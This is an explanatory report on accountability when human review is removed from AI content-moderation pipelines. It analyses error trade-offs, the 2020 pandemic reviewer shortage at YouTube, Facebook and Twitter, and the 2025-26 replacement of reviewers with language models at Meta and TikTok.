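# What happens to accountability when human review is removed from AI enforcement pipelines

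## Where do people sit in an enforcement pipeline, and what is accountability there?

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok set rules about what people may post and enforce them using software and paid reviewers. An enforcement pipeline is the series of steps involved: detecting a suspected violation, deciding what to do about it, notifying the user, hearing an appeal and, for some crimes, reporting to the authorities. In human review, a person looks at the post or account and can change the outcome. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, platforms lost much of their review workforce and let software act alone more often. In 2025 and 2026 they made a similar shift towards software, this time by choice and on a larger scale. By June 2026, AI was doing about half of all content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace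 90% of content review staff with AI*).

Platforms had enforced their rules with software such as spam filters, keyword blacklists and file matching for many years before the pandemic, according to the digital-rights group EFF. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist posts as "fairly recent". A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida material the company removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. Most posts, then, never reached a human reviewer, even when platforms employed many reviewers. Accountability depends on which steps have people in them and what those people have the power to do.

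### Why platforms automate

Volume is the obvious reason people don't review every enforcement decision. Users upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day by late 2021, a figure that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, repeats in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023). If a person spent thirty seconds on each of those attempts, the work would take roughly 104,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

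Speed matters too, because a harmful post does its damage while it waits for review. Software can remove a post seconds after publication, but a reviewer has to work through a queue. TikTok researchers Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Filter-And-Refine* that human moderators have good judgment but that their work is slow, expensive and hard to scale. Ofcom adds that hiring more reviewers brings diminishing returns if a platform already sends them the worst and most widely viewed posts first, because each extra reviewer will handle milder material.

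The remaining reason is the harm the work does to moderators. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites high rates of burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress among them. EFF is generally wary of automated moderation but counts relief for these workers as its main benefit. It also notes that the people who label training data for the AI see much the same material.

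### One post on its way through

Suppose someone uploads a short video. The platform's software first checks it by hash matching, which the British minister Murray (2026) described to Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* as comparing content with a database of known illegal material. The software compares hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so the platform need not keep the material itself. A match typically blocks the video before anyone sees it. No one reviews the upload, but a person may well have judged the original before its hash went into the database, and the reliability of every later match depends on that judgment.

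Matching gets harder when the platform also wants to catch altered copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. A person sees at once that the screenshot should go and the corrected version should stay. Software loose enough to catch the screenshot may also take down the correction.

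If the video matches nothing, a classifier, which is a model trained on earlier human decisions, estimates how likely it is to break a given rule. Some platforms now use large language models that can process images for this, and Wang and colleagues describe TikTok's system. Running such a model on every upload would take too much computing power, so a simpler filter first compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples, some of them picked by human annotators, and drops the 97.5 percent of traffic that resembles them least. The system then puts a yes-or-no question about each remaining video to the language model and turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score. In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, this raised the number of automatic actions by 41 percent while using 1.5 percent of the computing power that full deployment would need. Wang and colleagues acknowledge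 that the filter can miss violations. A video it drops never reaches the language model and is unlikely to reach a reviewer unless a user reports it.

User reports are the other way into the pipeline, and they do not guarantee human review either. At Meta, software handles a report by itself when it can analyse the post, and may or may not take action.

A score is only a prediction, so the platform needs a rule for turning it into an action. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a review team. The rule is usually a threshold, a score above which the software acts without human review. People set the threshold, and their choice is probably one of the most consequential in the pipeline, though they never see the posts it affects. YouTube automates decisions only when confidence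 is high, and says that in most cases a trained reviewer evaluates flagged content before any action is taken.

A reviewer who checks a decision before it is carried out can stop a mistake from affecting anybody. This is most valuable where the decision depends on context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, since whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between two people. Reviewers can also pass hard cases to specialists. But review takes time, and suspect posts often stay up until a reviewer reaches them, so somebody has to decide which posts to review first. Ofcom gives the example of a highly abusive post with 100 views an hour and a milder, less clear-cut one with 10,000 views an hour and rising. It is not obvious which should go first. A few services, including Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life, avoid the problem by having people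 screen everything before publication.

AI can also shorten the review queue by taking out posts that don't break the rules. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how Meta uses language models to do this when it is sure that a post is allowed. This gives reviewers more time for harder cases. But when the model is wrong, rule-breaking content stays up, and a reviewer who might have caught the mistake never sees the post.

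Once the platform has acted against the video, it should tell the uploader. YouTube sends an email that explains the decision and names the policy or law concerned. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires platforms to give reasons. People shape this step mostly in advance, by writing the rules and the standard messages. A reviewer who has picked the rule that a video breaks has at least part of a reason to pass on. A classifier's score of 0.93 doesn't explain the decision, so someone has to design the system to supply a reason with the score.

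The uploader can then appeal. Usually, the uploader adds an explanation, a moderator looks again, and the platform either upholds the removal or restores the video. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns. YouTube says that a human reviews every appeal, but PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* records complaints in November 2025 from creators who doubted this after receiving rejections within minutes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, lists the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts among the tasks that people will still do, but makes no such commitment for appeals over single posts.

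Users can also appeal outside the platform. Meta's Oversight Board can uphold or overturn the company's decisions, and its case decisions bind Meta, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The Board dealt with content for years and, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, has only now taken up the company's approach to disabling accounts. Users in the EU can also go to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation certified under the DSA, whose rulings do not bind the platform. People review cases at this stage whatever the platform has automated, but they see only the cases that users bring.

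Some violations are also crimes. Platforms report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, a US clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A person at this step can check that the software classified the material correctly before a name goes to investigators. A platform cannot take back a police inquiry the way it can restore a removed video. Meta keeps people in charge of informing law enforcement when the law requires it.

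Finally, the platform has to check how well the pipeline works. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) separates two purposes of human review: deciding individual cases, and re-examining a sample of past decisions, both automated and human, to find systematic faults. The second kind of review doesn't help anyone in real time. Ofcom also wants people to look at content the software did not detect, because a sample of detected posts cannot include the violations the software missed. Facebook had an outside advisory group assess its accuracy audits and published the results in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The group found the audits well designed "if executed as described", which is a significant condition.

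Meta says of its 2026 plans that "people will remain at the center of our approach", but that phrase alone doesn't specify where in the pipeline they will work. People who write policy, train models and measure performance are part of the pipeline, but a user whose post the software removes may never deal with any of them. If a platform drops the check before action and keeps staffed appeals and sampling, more of its mistakes will affect users, but it can still correct them. If it also automates appeals, a mistake that the model repeats on appeal may be found only through sampling. If people stop sampling too, the company no longer knows its own error rate. The positions also depend on one another. YouTube continuously feeds data from human reviews into most of its automated systems, so a platform that cuts reviewers also leaves its software with fewer new decisions to learn from.

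### What a reviewer changes in the numbers

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content or an account that broke no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that the platform leaves in place. Precision is the share of the platform's actions that were correct, and recall is the share of all violations that it acted on.

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. A classifier catches 9,000 of the violations and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 990,000 innocent posts. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, the removals have a precision of 64.5 percent (9,000 out of 13,950) and a recall of 90 percent (9,000 out of 10,000). More than a third of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier lets 99.5 percent of innocent posts through, because innocent posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1.

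If reviewers check all 13,950 flagged posts before anything happens to them and clear 90 percent of the wrong flags, they spare 4,455 innocent posts. If they also mistakenly clear 5 percent of the correct flags, 450 violations stay up.

| Arrangement | Violations removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier acts alone | 9,000 | 4,950 | 1,000 | 64.5% | 90% |
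| Reviewers check every flag | 8,550 | 495 | 1,450 | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| Classifier alone, stricter threshold | 6,500 | 495 | 3,500 | 92.9% | 65% |

Without the reviewers, the platform can accept the 4,950 wrongful removals or raise the threshold. In the last row, the threshold is strict enough to bring wrongful removals back down to 495, and we assume the classifier then catches 6,500 violations. A real classifier might miss more or fewer, but a stricter threshold generally reduces wrongful removals and lets more violations through. Meta openly made this trade in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Which error is worse depends on the rule. A platform may reasonably tolerate more false alarms for images of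 child abuse than for rude jokes.

The checker in this arithmetic need not be a person. A classifier that removed 8,550 violations and only 495 innocent posts on its own would do as well as the classifier and reviewers together, and the argument for replacing reviewers amounts to a claim to have such a classifier. Appeals cannot easily replace the check before action. If one in ten of the 4,950 wrongly treated users appealed and every appeal succeeded, 4,455 wrongful removals would remain.

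In real figures of this kind, an overall average may be far from what one group of users experiences. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) refers to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which said that its algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time. Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. The platform estimates precision by having people re-examine a sample of its removals, but to estimate recall it must find the violations it missed. In the example, 1,000 of the 986,050 posts that the classifier never flagged are violations, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about one.

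### Four tests of accountability

Precision and recall describe how often a pipeline is wrong. They leave open what happens to the authors of the 495 innocent posts that disappear even with reviewers in place, or to the targets of the 1,450 violations that stay up. Accountability concerns those people, and it comes down to four tests:

1. The affected person gets a true reason for the decision.
2. That person can contest the decision before someone able to change it.
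3. The platform corrects an error in the system as well as in the case.
4. An identifiable party answers for the result.

The affected person may be someone whose post was removed or whose report the platform rejected. A reason lets them judge whether to appeal and how to behave next time. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention small businesses whose harmless-looking advertisements Facebook's software removed in the autumn of 2020. The owners lost revenue and, because they did not understand the removals, had no way to avoid another. The reason must also be true. A notice that cites the wrong rule, or attributes a software decision to a human reviewer, is arguably worse than a vague one because it leads the user to argue the wrong point.

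The chance to contest a decision matters because the platform often lacks the decisive fact. SCL's legal commentary *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* points out that information from outside the platform can determine guilt or innocence for many offences. The user often has this information, but a classifier or first reviewer is unlikely to. York and McSherry therefore ask that users be able to supply context and that human moderators decide the appeal. Human sign-off does not pass the test if the reviewer has only a few seconds per case or no authority to restore an account, because that reviewer cannot really change the outcome.

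Correction in the system is the easiest test to overlook, because a successful appeal looks like the end of the matter. Suppose a platform wrongly adds the fingerprint of a harmless news photograph to its matching database. One user appeals and gets the photograph back. Unless someone also deletes the fingerprint, the software will keep blocking every other copy, and each new user will have to win the same appeal. A badly set threshold has the same effect on a larger scale. To pass this test, a platform needs a way for appeals staff to report errors to the people who maintain the models and databases, and someone in that process with time to look for patterns.

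A user, a court or a regulator must also be able to identify who was responsible for the result and demand a remedy. A pipeline may combine one company's model, a contractor's reviewers and the platform's own rules, and each party can blame the others. York and McSherry would have platforms audit outside vendors against the platforms' own standards, which leaves responsibility with the company that took the action. Ofcom writes that human review "supports accountability", and "supports" seems the right word. A reviewer can explain a decision, reverse it or notice that it belongs to a pattern, but the employer decides whether the reviewer may do any of these things and has to answer when nobody does.

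## What happened when platforms sent their reviewers home in 2020?

In mid-March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each announced that fewer people would check posts and that software would more often act alone. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, a legal commentary from that month, called this a natural experiment and urged the companies to keep data on it. The pandemic took reviewers away suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the software's quality. The episode is therefore better evidence of what reviewers contribute than a planned reorganisation, which a company carries out when it thinks the software is ready.

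Reviewers could not easily work from home. Some lacked the hardware, and the companies worried about showing users' posts outside controlled offices. Contractors would also have faced disturbing material without proper mental-health support, perhaps with children in the house. In a letter dated 14 May, Facebook (2020) told a British parliamentary committee that around half of its 35,000 safety and security staff reviewed content directly, and that it had sent those people home in March. It gave the most sensitive work to full-time employees, and by the date of the letter most reviewers could work from home. Facebook therefore always had some reviewers, and the shortage probably eased during the second quarter.

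Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all expected errors. Facebook told users that it would "make more mistakes", and Zuckerberg said that it might be "a little less effective in the near term", according to Michigan Public (2020). Twitter and YouTube kept some protection against the heaviest penalties, while Facebook cut back on appeals. YouTube withheld strikes, the penalties that can add up to the loss of a channel, from videos that its software removed without review, unless it had high confidence in the decision. Creators could still appeal, but with delays. Twitter (2020) promised not to suspend any account permanently based only on automated systems. It also announced daily quality checks, according to the press release in Zawya's *Twitter expands its safety rules in relation to COVID-19*. Facebook let users register their disagreement with a removal but warned that "we likely won't review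 content a second time", as the human-rights group WITNESS noted in *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020).

### YouTube removes more

YouTube later explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it had two options. It could scale back its automated enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more rule-breaking videos up. Or it could "cast a wider net", knowing that many videos would get no human review and that it would remove some that broke no rules. It chose the second option, and knowingly accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety.

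Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) compares video and comment removals before and after the change. MyJoyOnline (2020) gives the exact number of appeals. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020) reports the reinstatements, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports the removals for violent extremism.

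| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals against removals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Comments removed | 694 million | 2.1 billion |

As removals rose, the share that creators appealed barely changed, from 2.7 percent to 2.9 percent, but appeals were twice as likely to succeed. If YouTube had removed more videos at the same accuracy, there would have been more appeals and reinstatements, but no obvious reason for the reversal rate to change. The doubling therefore fits YouTube's own account that it accepted lower precision. However, the reversal rate covers only removals that were appealed, so it is not the error rate for all 11.4 million.

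In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged, which makes the size of the change less surprising. Once YouTube let the software remove videos without this check, it wrongly removed some that reviewers would have cleared.

YouTube reported that removals more than tripled for content its systems suspected of links to violent extremism or potential harm to children. The potentially harmful content included dares, challenges and other "innocently posted content" that might endanger minors. TheWrap reports that child safety removals alone only doubled, but child safety was still the largest single reason for removal, at about a third of the total. The Cato Institute cautioned that the extra removals did not necessarily mean YouTube caught more abuse, since they might include clips of families at swimming pools.

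The extra removals had no visible effect on how often people watched rule-breaking videos. YouTube estimates this with its violative view rate, the share of all views, excluding spam, that go to videos that violate its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate was 0.17 to 0.20 percent in the first quarter and 0.18 to 0.21 percent in the second. MyJoyOnline reports that three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so removing them could hardly change a measure based on views, though quick removal is also one reason a video has few views. The rate might have risen without the extra removals. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* also explains that the rate can rise temporarily after a rule change, and YouTube was removing Covid-19 misinformation at the time.

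In September YouTube started bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" (Tubefilter, 2020). According to the passage of the interview that Low (2020) reposted, YouTube uses people because their decisions "tend to be more nuanced" on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. Mohan still saw a use for software, "even if it is to just remove the most obvious offenders", according to YouGov.

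### Facebook, Instagram and Twitter

Enforcement at Facebook and Instagram rose for some rules and fell sharply for others. Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer reviewers the company had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on both services, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) gives figures for the first two quarters of 2020, and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* adds the third, when more reviewers were working.

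| Posts acted on, 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
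| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

On Facebook itself, the company acted on 911,000 suicide and self-injury posts, down from 1.7 million. Rosen added that the company had still prioritised the most harmful posts in the affected categories. That may well be true, but we can't confirm it from these figures because they count every post equally, however harmful it was.

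The drop in Facebook's enforcement in categories other than hate speech looks more like the result of a shortage of reviewers than of a decision to tolerate violations. Facebook announced no such policy, and its action on hate speech more than doubled in the same quarter. Tubefilter, citing a report in Protocol, oversimplified when it described Facebook as having erred towards removing less and YouTube towards removing more.

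Appeals almost disappeared. Rosen wrote that Facebook "couldn't always offer them", although staff reviewed many of the cases where users disagreed with a decision and restored some posts. EFF found no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter and very few on Facebook. In the first quarter, the company removed about a million Instagram posts for child nudity or exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half as many and restored ten. EFF inferred that far more wrongly removed posts stayed down. It is hard to explain the figures otherwise, because nothing suggests that the software became nearly error-free in three months.

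Facebook did correct some errors without waiting for users to appeal. It restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it had removed as terrorist content, none of them after an appeal, and another 135,000 that it had removed under its rules on organised hate. The company may have found errors that affected many posts and restored those posts in bulk, which would also have helped users who never complained. On Instagram, though, it restored only 70 of more than 380,000 posts removed as terrorist content. EFF links the difference between the two services to access to appeals, but appeals cannot explain the 533,000 restorations on Facebook, because none of them followed an appeal.

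Facebook also did not calculate the prevalence, or share of views, of violent and graphic content or of adult nudity that quarter, because it prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. It therefore had no estimate of how much violent content users were seeing in the quarter when its action on that content fell by 41 percent.

Twitter reports by half-year, so its figures for January to June 2020 mix about ten ordinary weeks with the start of the pandemic. Even so, Twitter acted on 34 percent fewer accounts for abuse, 35 percent fewer for hateful conduct and 49 percent fewer for promoting suicide or self-harm. Enforcement against nude images shared without consent fell by 58 percent. Twitter blamed disruption from Covid-19 for part of the decline. Enforcement against child sexual exploitation rose by 68 percent, which Twitter attributed to expanding the teams that work on it.

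### Why the errors went in opposite directions

When reviewers became scarce, YouTube removed many of the posts that its software flagged as possible violations and nobody had time to check. Facebook, according to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), let software remove a post when a violation was "near-certain" and otherwise put the post in a ranked queue for reviewers. With fewer reviewers, posts in that queue stay up longer.

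The classifier in the earlier example flagged 9,000 violations and 4,950 innocent posts. Suppose reviewers can now check only half of each group. If the platform removes the unchecked half, it takes down 2,475 innocent posts. If it leaves the unchecked half alone, 4,500 violations stay up. The software and the number of reviewers are the same in both cases, so which error the platform makes depends on the default for unchecked posts, which managers set.

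Lawfare had expected the platforms to err toward removing too much, as their announcements suggested. Facebook's results differed partly because some of its automatic enforcement depended on people. Rosen explained that reviewers of suicide, self-injury and child-exploitation material also help improve the technology that finds identical and near-identical copies. When a reviewer is missing, the platform therefore loses a decision and all the automatic removals of copies that would have followed from it. This could explain how Instagram's count for suicide and self-injury fell by 79 percent while many reviewers were still at work.

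Hate speech enforcement relied less on human reviewers in the short run. Facebook had extended its automated tools in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved them in English during the first quarter, then made further gains in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on, the share it found before users reported it rose from 89 to 95 percent. But hate speech was one of the areas in which YouTube found human judgment more nuanced than software's, so more automated removals do not show that the removals were correct. Facebook had also largely suspended appeals, so its users had little chance to show that a removal was wrong.

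At Twitter, too, software often found material for people to judge. Twitter reported that, of the abusive content it acted on in the second half of 2020, technology had surfaced 65 percent "for human review". Such a process slows down without reviewers, however good the detection. Software can recognise nudity, for example, but the picture seldom shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Terrorist material is easier to match against known examples, for which Twitter used the industry's shared hash database. Account removals under its rule against such material rose by 5 percent during the disruption.

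This account leaves at least one result unexplained. Rosen described reviewers as essential to enforcement against child exploitation in general, yet action in that category halved on Instagram and rose by 10 percent on Facebook. Facebook may already have had more known images to match against, or the company may have assigned its remaining reviewers differently, but its report does not give the reason.

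### How much of the change came from the missing reviewers?

Sending reviewers home in the spring of 2020 was an imperfect natural experiment because much else changed at the same time. People in lockdown spent more time online, and UNESCO reported that hate speech posts increased on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube after the pandemic began. More violations would have led to more removals even if every reviewer had stayed at work. The platforms were also widening their rules. Twitter, for instance, started requiring people to delete posts that denied official health advice or promoted ineffective treatments. Part of the rise in removals must come from these changes and, for Facebook's hate speech figures, from new software.

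However, more posts and wider rules should have increased action on self-harm, so they cannot easily explain a fall. Instagram's enforcement figures for suicide and child exploitation also fell by half or more when reviewers left and returned to their earlier levels by the autumn, which suggests that the loss of reviewers contributed to the fall. Rosen credited better AI for some of the improvement in detection that quarter, so the return of reviewers may not explain all of it. Twitter acted on 77 percent more accounts for hateful conduct in the second half of the year, but its recovery is harder to interpret because it expanded that rule in September and again in December.

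The choice of baseline affects the size of some changes. YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020 were nearly double those of the first quarter, when it removed relatively few videos. They were only about 25% higher than in the second quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed about 9 million videos, according to the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020). For suicide and self-injury, Instagram's figures are better evidence than Facebook's. Facebook's action on these posts had already dropped from 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly over before the reviewers went home. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also records later revisions to the company's figures for this category.

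YouTube's appeals figures need similar care. The company put extra staff on appeals because it expected more mistakes, and faster decisions could have moved some reinstatements into the second quarter. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that a reinstatement may relate to an appeal or removal from an earlier quarter. Appeals were also rising before the pandemic. Tubefilter's *community guidelines enforcement report* lists 109,000 for the last quarter of 2019, with 22 percent of the videos reinstated. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the company changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, so comparisons with 2019 are rough. Still, the rise in the reversal rate from 22 to 25 and then to 50 percent is a clear break from the earlier trend, and extra staff would explain faster decisions better than they would explain more decisions in the creator's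 favour. Together with YouTube's own statement that it accepted lower accuracy, this is good evidence that wrongful removals increased, though it doesn't show by how many.

The size of these errors is a poor guide to enforcement in 2026. Platforms did not yet use large language models for this work in 2020, and newer AI reviewers may make far fewer mistakes at the same threshold. They may also need fewer labelled examples to apply a written rule, which would reduce the dependence that hurt Instagram. But any system that makes errors still needs a way to handle uncertain cases, and someone still has to verify the material in a matching database. The platforms also had only days to prepare in 2020, while a company that plans to replace its reviewers can first run the software alongside them and compare the results. However, YouTube could assign people to handle the surge in appeals in 2020,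 which a platform that automates both removals and appeals could not do.

Some emergency measures outlasted the emergency. EFF had warned at the start that crisis measures often persist, and it asked platforms to commit to restoring human review. In August 2020, a month before YouTube's reviewers began to return, King and Gotimer announced that Facebook would use automated systems first for more content "across all types of violations". Reviewers would see fewer low-severity reports about posts with small audiences and spend more time on appeals and on training and checking the software. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that Facebook was still turning away some reports that its software rated as lower risk. Facebook told those users this was because of "a high volume of reports right now", more than three years after it had first sent its reviewers home.

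## Does AI now make fewer mistakes than the reviewers it replaces?

In 2020 the platforms warned that software would make more mistakes than the reviewers it stood in for. In 2026 Meta says that in its tests language models make fewer mistakes than people on average, and it gives this as its reason for giving the models the work. The claim is plausible, because reviewers work quickly through long queues of unpleasant material and often get things wrong. But Meta has published only a few averages and little about how it measured them, and an average can improve while some users fare much worse than before.

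### The replacement at Meta

By May 2025, Meta was "beginning to see" language models outperform people "for select policy areas", according to a company quarterly report quoted by WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a broader move to more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", and said it would adopt each one only after it had consistently beaten the current method. It said AI suits repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. It also said it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

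Three months later, in June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over half of the requests at Meta that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The half excludes moderation that software already did, which was much of the total. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) adds that the Financial Times had four sources, that the plan covers advertisements as well as posts, and that people usually still handled appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, but 凤凰网科技 and Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more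 anyway* (2026) place it in 2026.

The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its spending on AI. Meta denies that cost is the motive and says the aim is better quality. The company still stood to gain if its own tests showed that AI makes fewer mistakes, although that doesn't make the results false.

Contractors lost their jobs first. Covalen, an Irish firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, made about 300 people redundant after consultations that began in November 2025. In April 2026 it put another 720 Dublin roles at risk, according to RTÉ's *Covalen informs Government of threatened job cuts*. *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a record kept by the EU agency Eurofound, puts the firm's Dublin workforce at about 2,000 and attributes the cuts to Meta's decision to use fewer outside suppliers.

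Other losses are harder to attribute to AI. A contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut some 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026 and moved another 7,000 employees to different work. Those cuts ran across the whole company. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from the digital-rights network APC, says they reached the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms.

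In June, some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked good enough measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected this. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises further staff accounts, which the Guardian published on 25 November. Employees described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They said that the systems take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed, even if they know someone at Meta. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that teams shrank by half or two-thirds, which would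 be a deeper cut.

These are anonymous accounts from people whose colleagues were losing their jobs, and they describe cases rather than rates. When a platform halves a team while introducing a new model, it may run badly because the model is poor or because too few people are left to deal with its faults, and the accounts don't separate the two causes. Still, the staff see individual failures that don't show up in a company-wide average, and their complaint about languages other than English is specific enough to test.

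In the first half of 2026, Meta explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent and giving their work to AI agents, but it dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, an account of a Reuters investigation. That is some reason to think Meta would also retreat from automated moderation if it saw it failing, but moderation failures are harder for the company to see. Meta soon notices when an agent fails at an employee's job, because its own work is not getting done. A wrongly removed post harms the user instead, and Meta learns of the mistake only if it measures errors well or the user appeals.

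### The replacement at TikTok

TikTok has also cut moderators over the same period, though it has disclosed less about the numbers. It laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025. In July 2026 it cut its trust and safety team, which includes its moderators, for the second year running. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports job cuts in Singapore and cites media reports of others in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. TikTok did not answer the newspaper's questions about how many people in Singapore had to leave. TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reports that TikTok planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in its move to AI.

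TikTok began offering redundancy terms in Dublin in August 2026. It planned 320 new posts to offset the losses, but about 300 workers were to go overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). That total covers the whole office, so it is not a count of moderators. On 15 September, the company told Dublin staff of another round, as The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reports. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) describes the company's approach as "AI-first moderation" and reports that some dismissed moderators were contesting their treatment by November.

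In the TikTok trial described earlier, a language model raised the number of automatic actions by 41 percent. That figure measures how much more the software did alone, not whether it was more accurate than these moderators. Meta has directly compared software with people, so most of the evidence on relative accuracy concerns Meta.

### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main result is that its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. It gave these figures to the Financial Times in June and to the Guardian in November, when it said they came from "the latest tests". The meaning of both figures depends on what Meta counts as a mistake.

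Suppose reviewers check 100,000 posts, of which 20,000 break the rules. They remove 16,000 of the violations, miss 4,000, and also remove 2,000 posts that follow the rules. A model that finds 10 percent more violations removes 17,600 and misses 2,400. The number of posts it removes that follow the rules could be any of the following.

| Who decides, and what "mistakes" means | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
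|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Model, if mistakes are wrongful removals | 1,740 | 2,400 |
| Model, if mistakes are the share of removals that are wrong | 1,883 | 2,400 |
| Model, if mistakes are all errors of both kinds | 2,820 | 2,400 |

In the last row, the model makes 13 percent fewer errors in total but removes 41 percent more innocent posts than the reviewers did. The total falls because the model misses fewer violations. Meta told the Guardian that its figure concerned mistakes "when enforcing against violating content". This perhaps favours one of the middle rows, but the phrase is too vague to rule out the last, so more users may be losing harmless posts even if Meta's figure is accurate.

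The company's most striking result is for sexual solicitation by adults, where its AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. If the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, which is a poor baseline and a strong argument for change. But reviewers see only the posts that reach their queue. If the AI, which can scan every post, also searched ones that no reviewer had opened, part of its advantage came from checking more posts, and the result is weaker evidence that it has better judgment.

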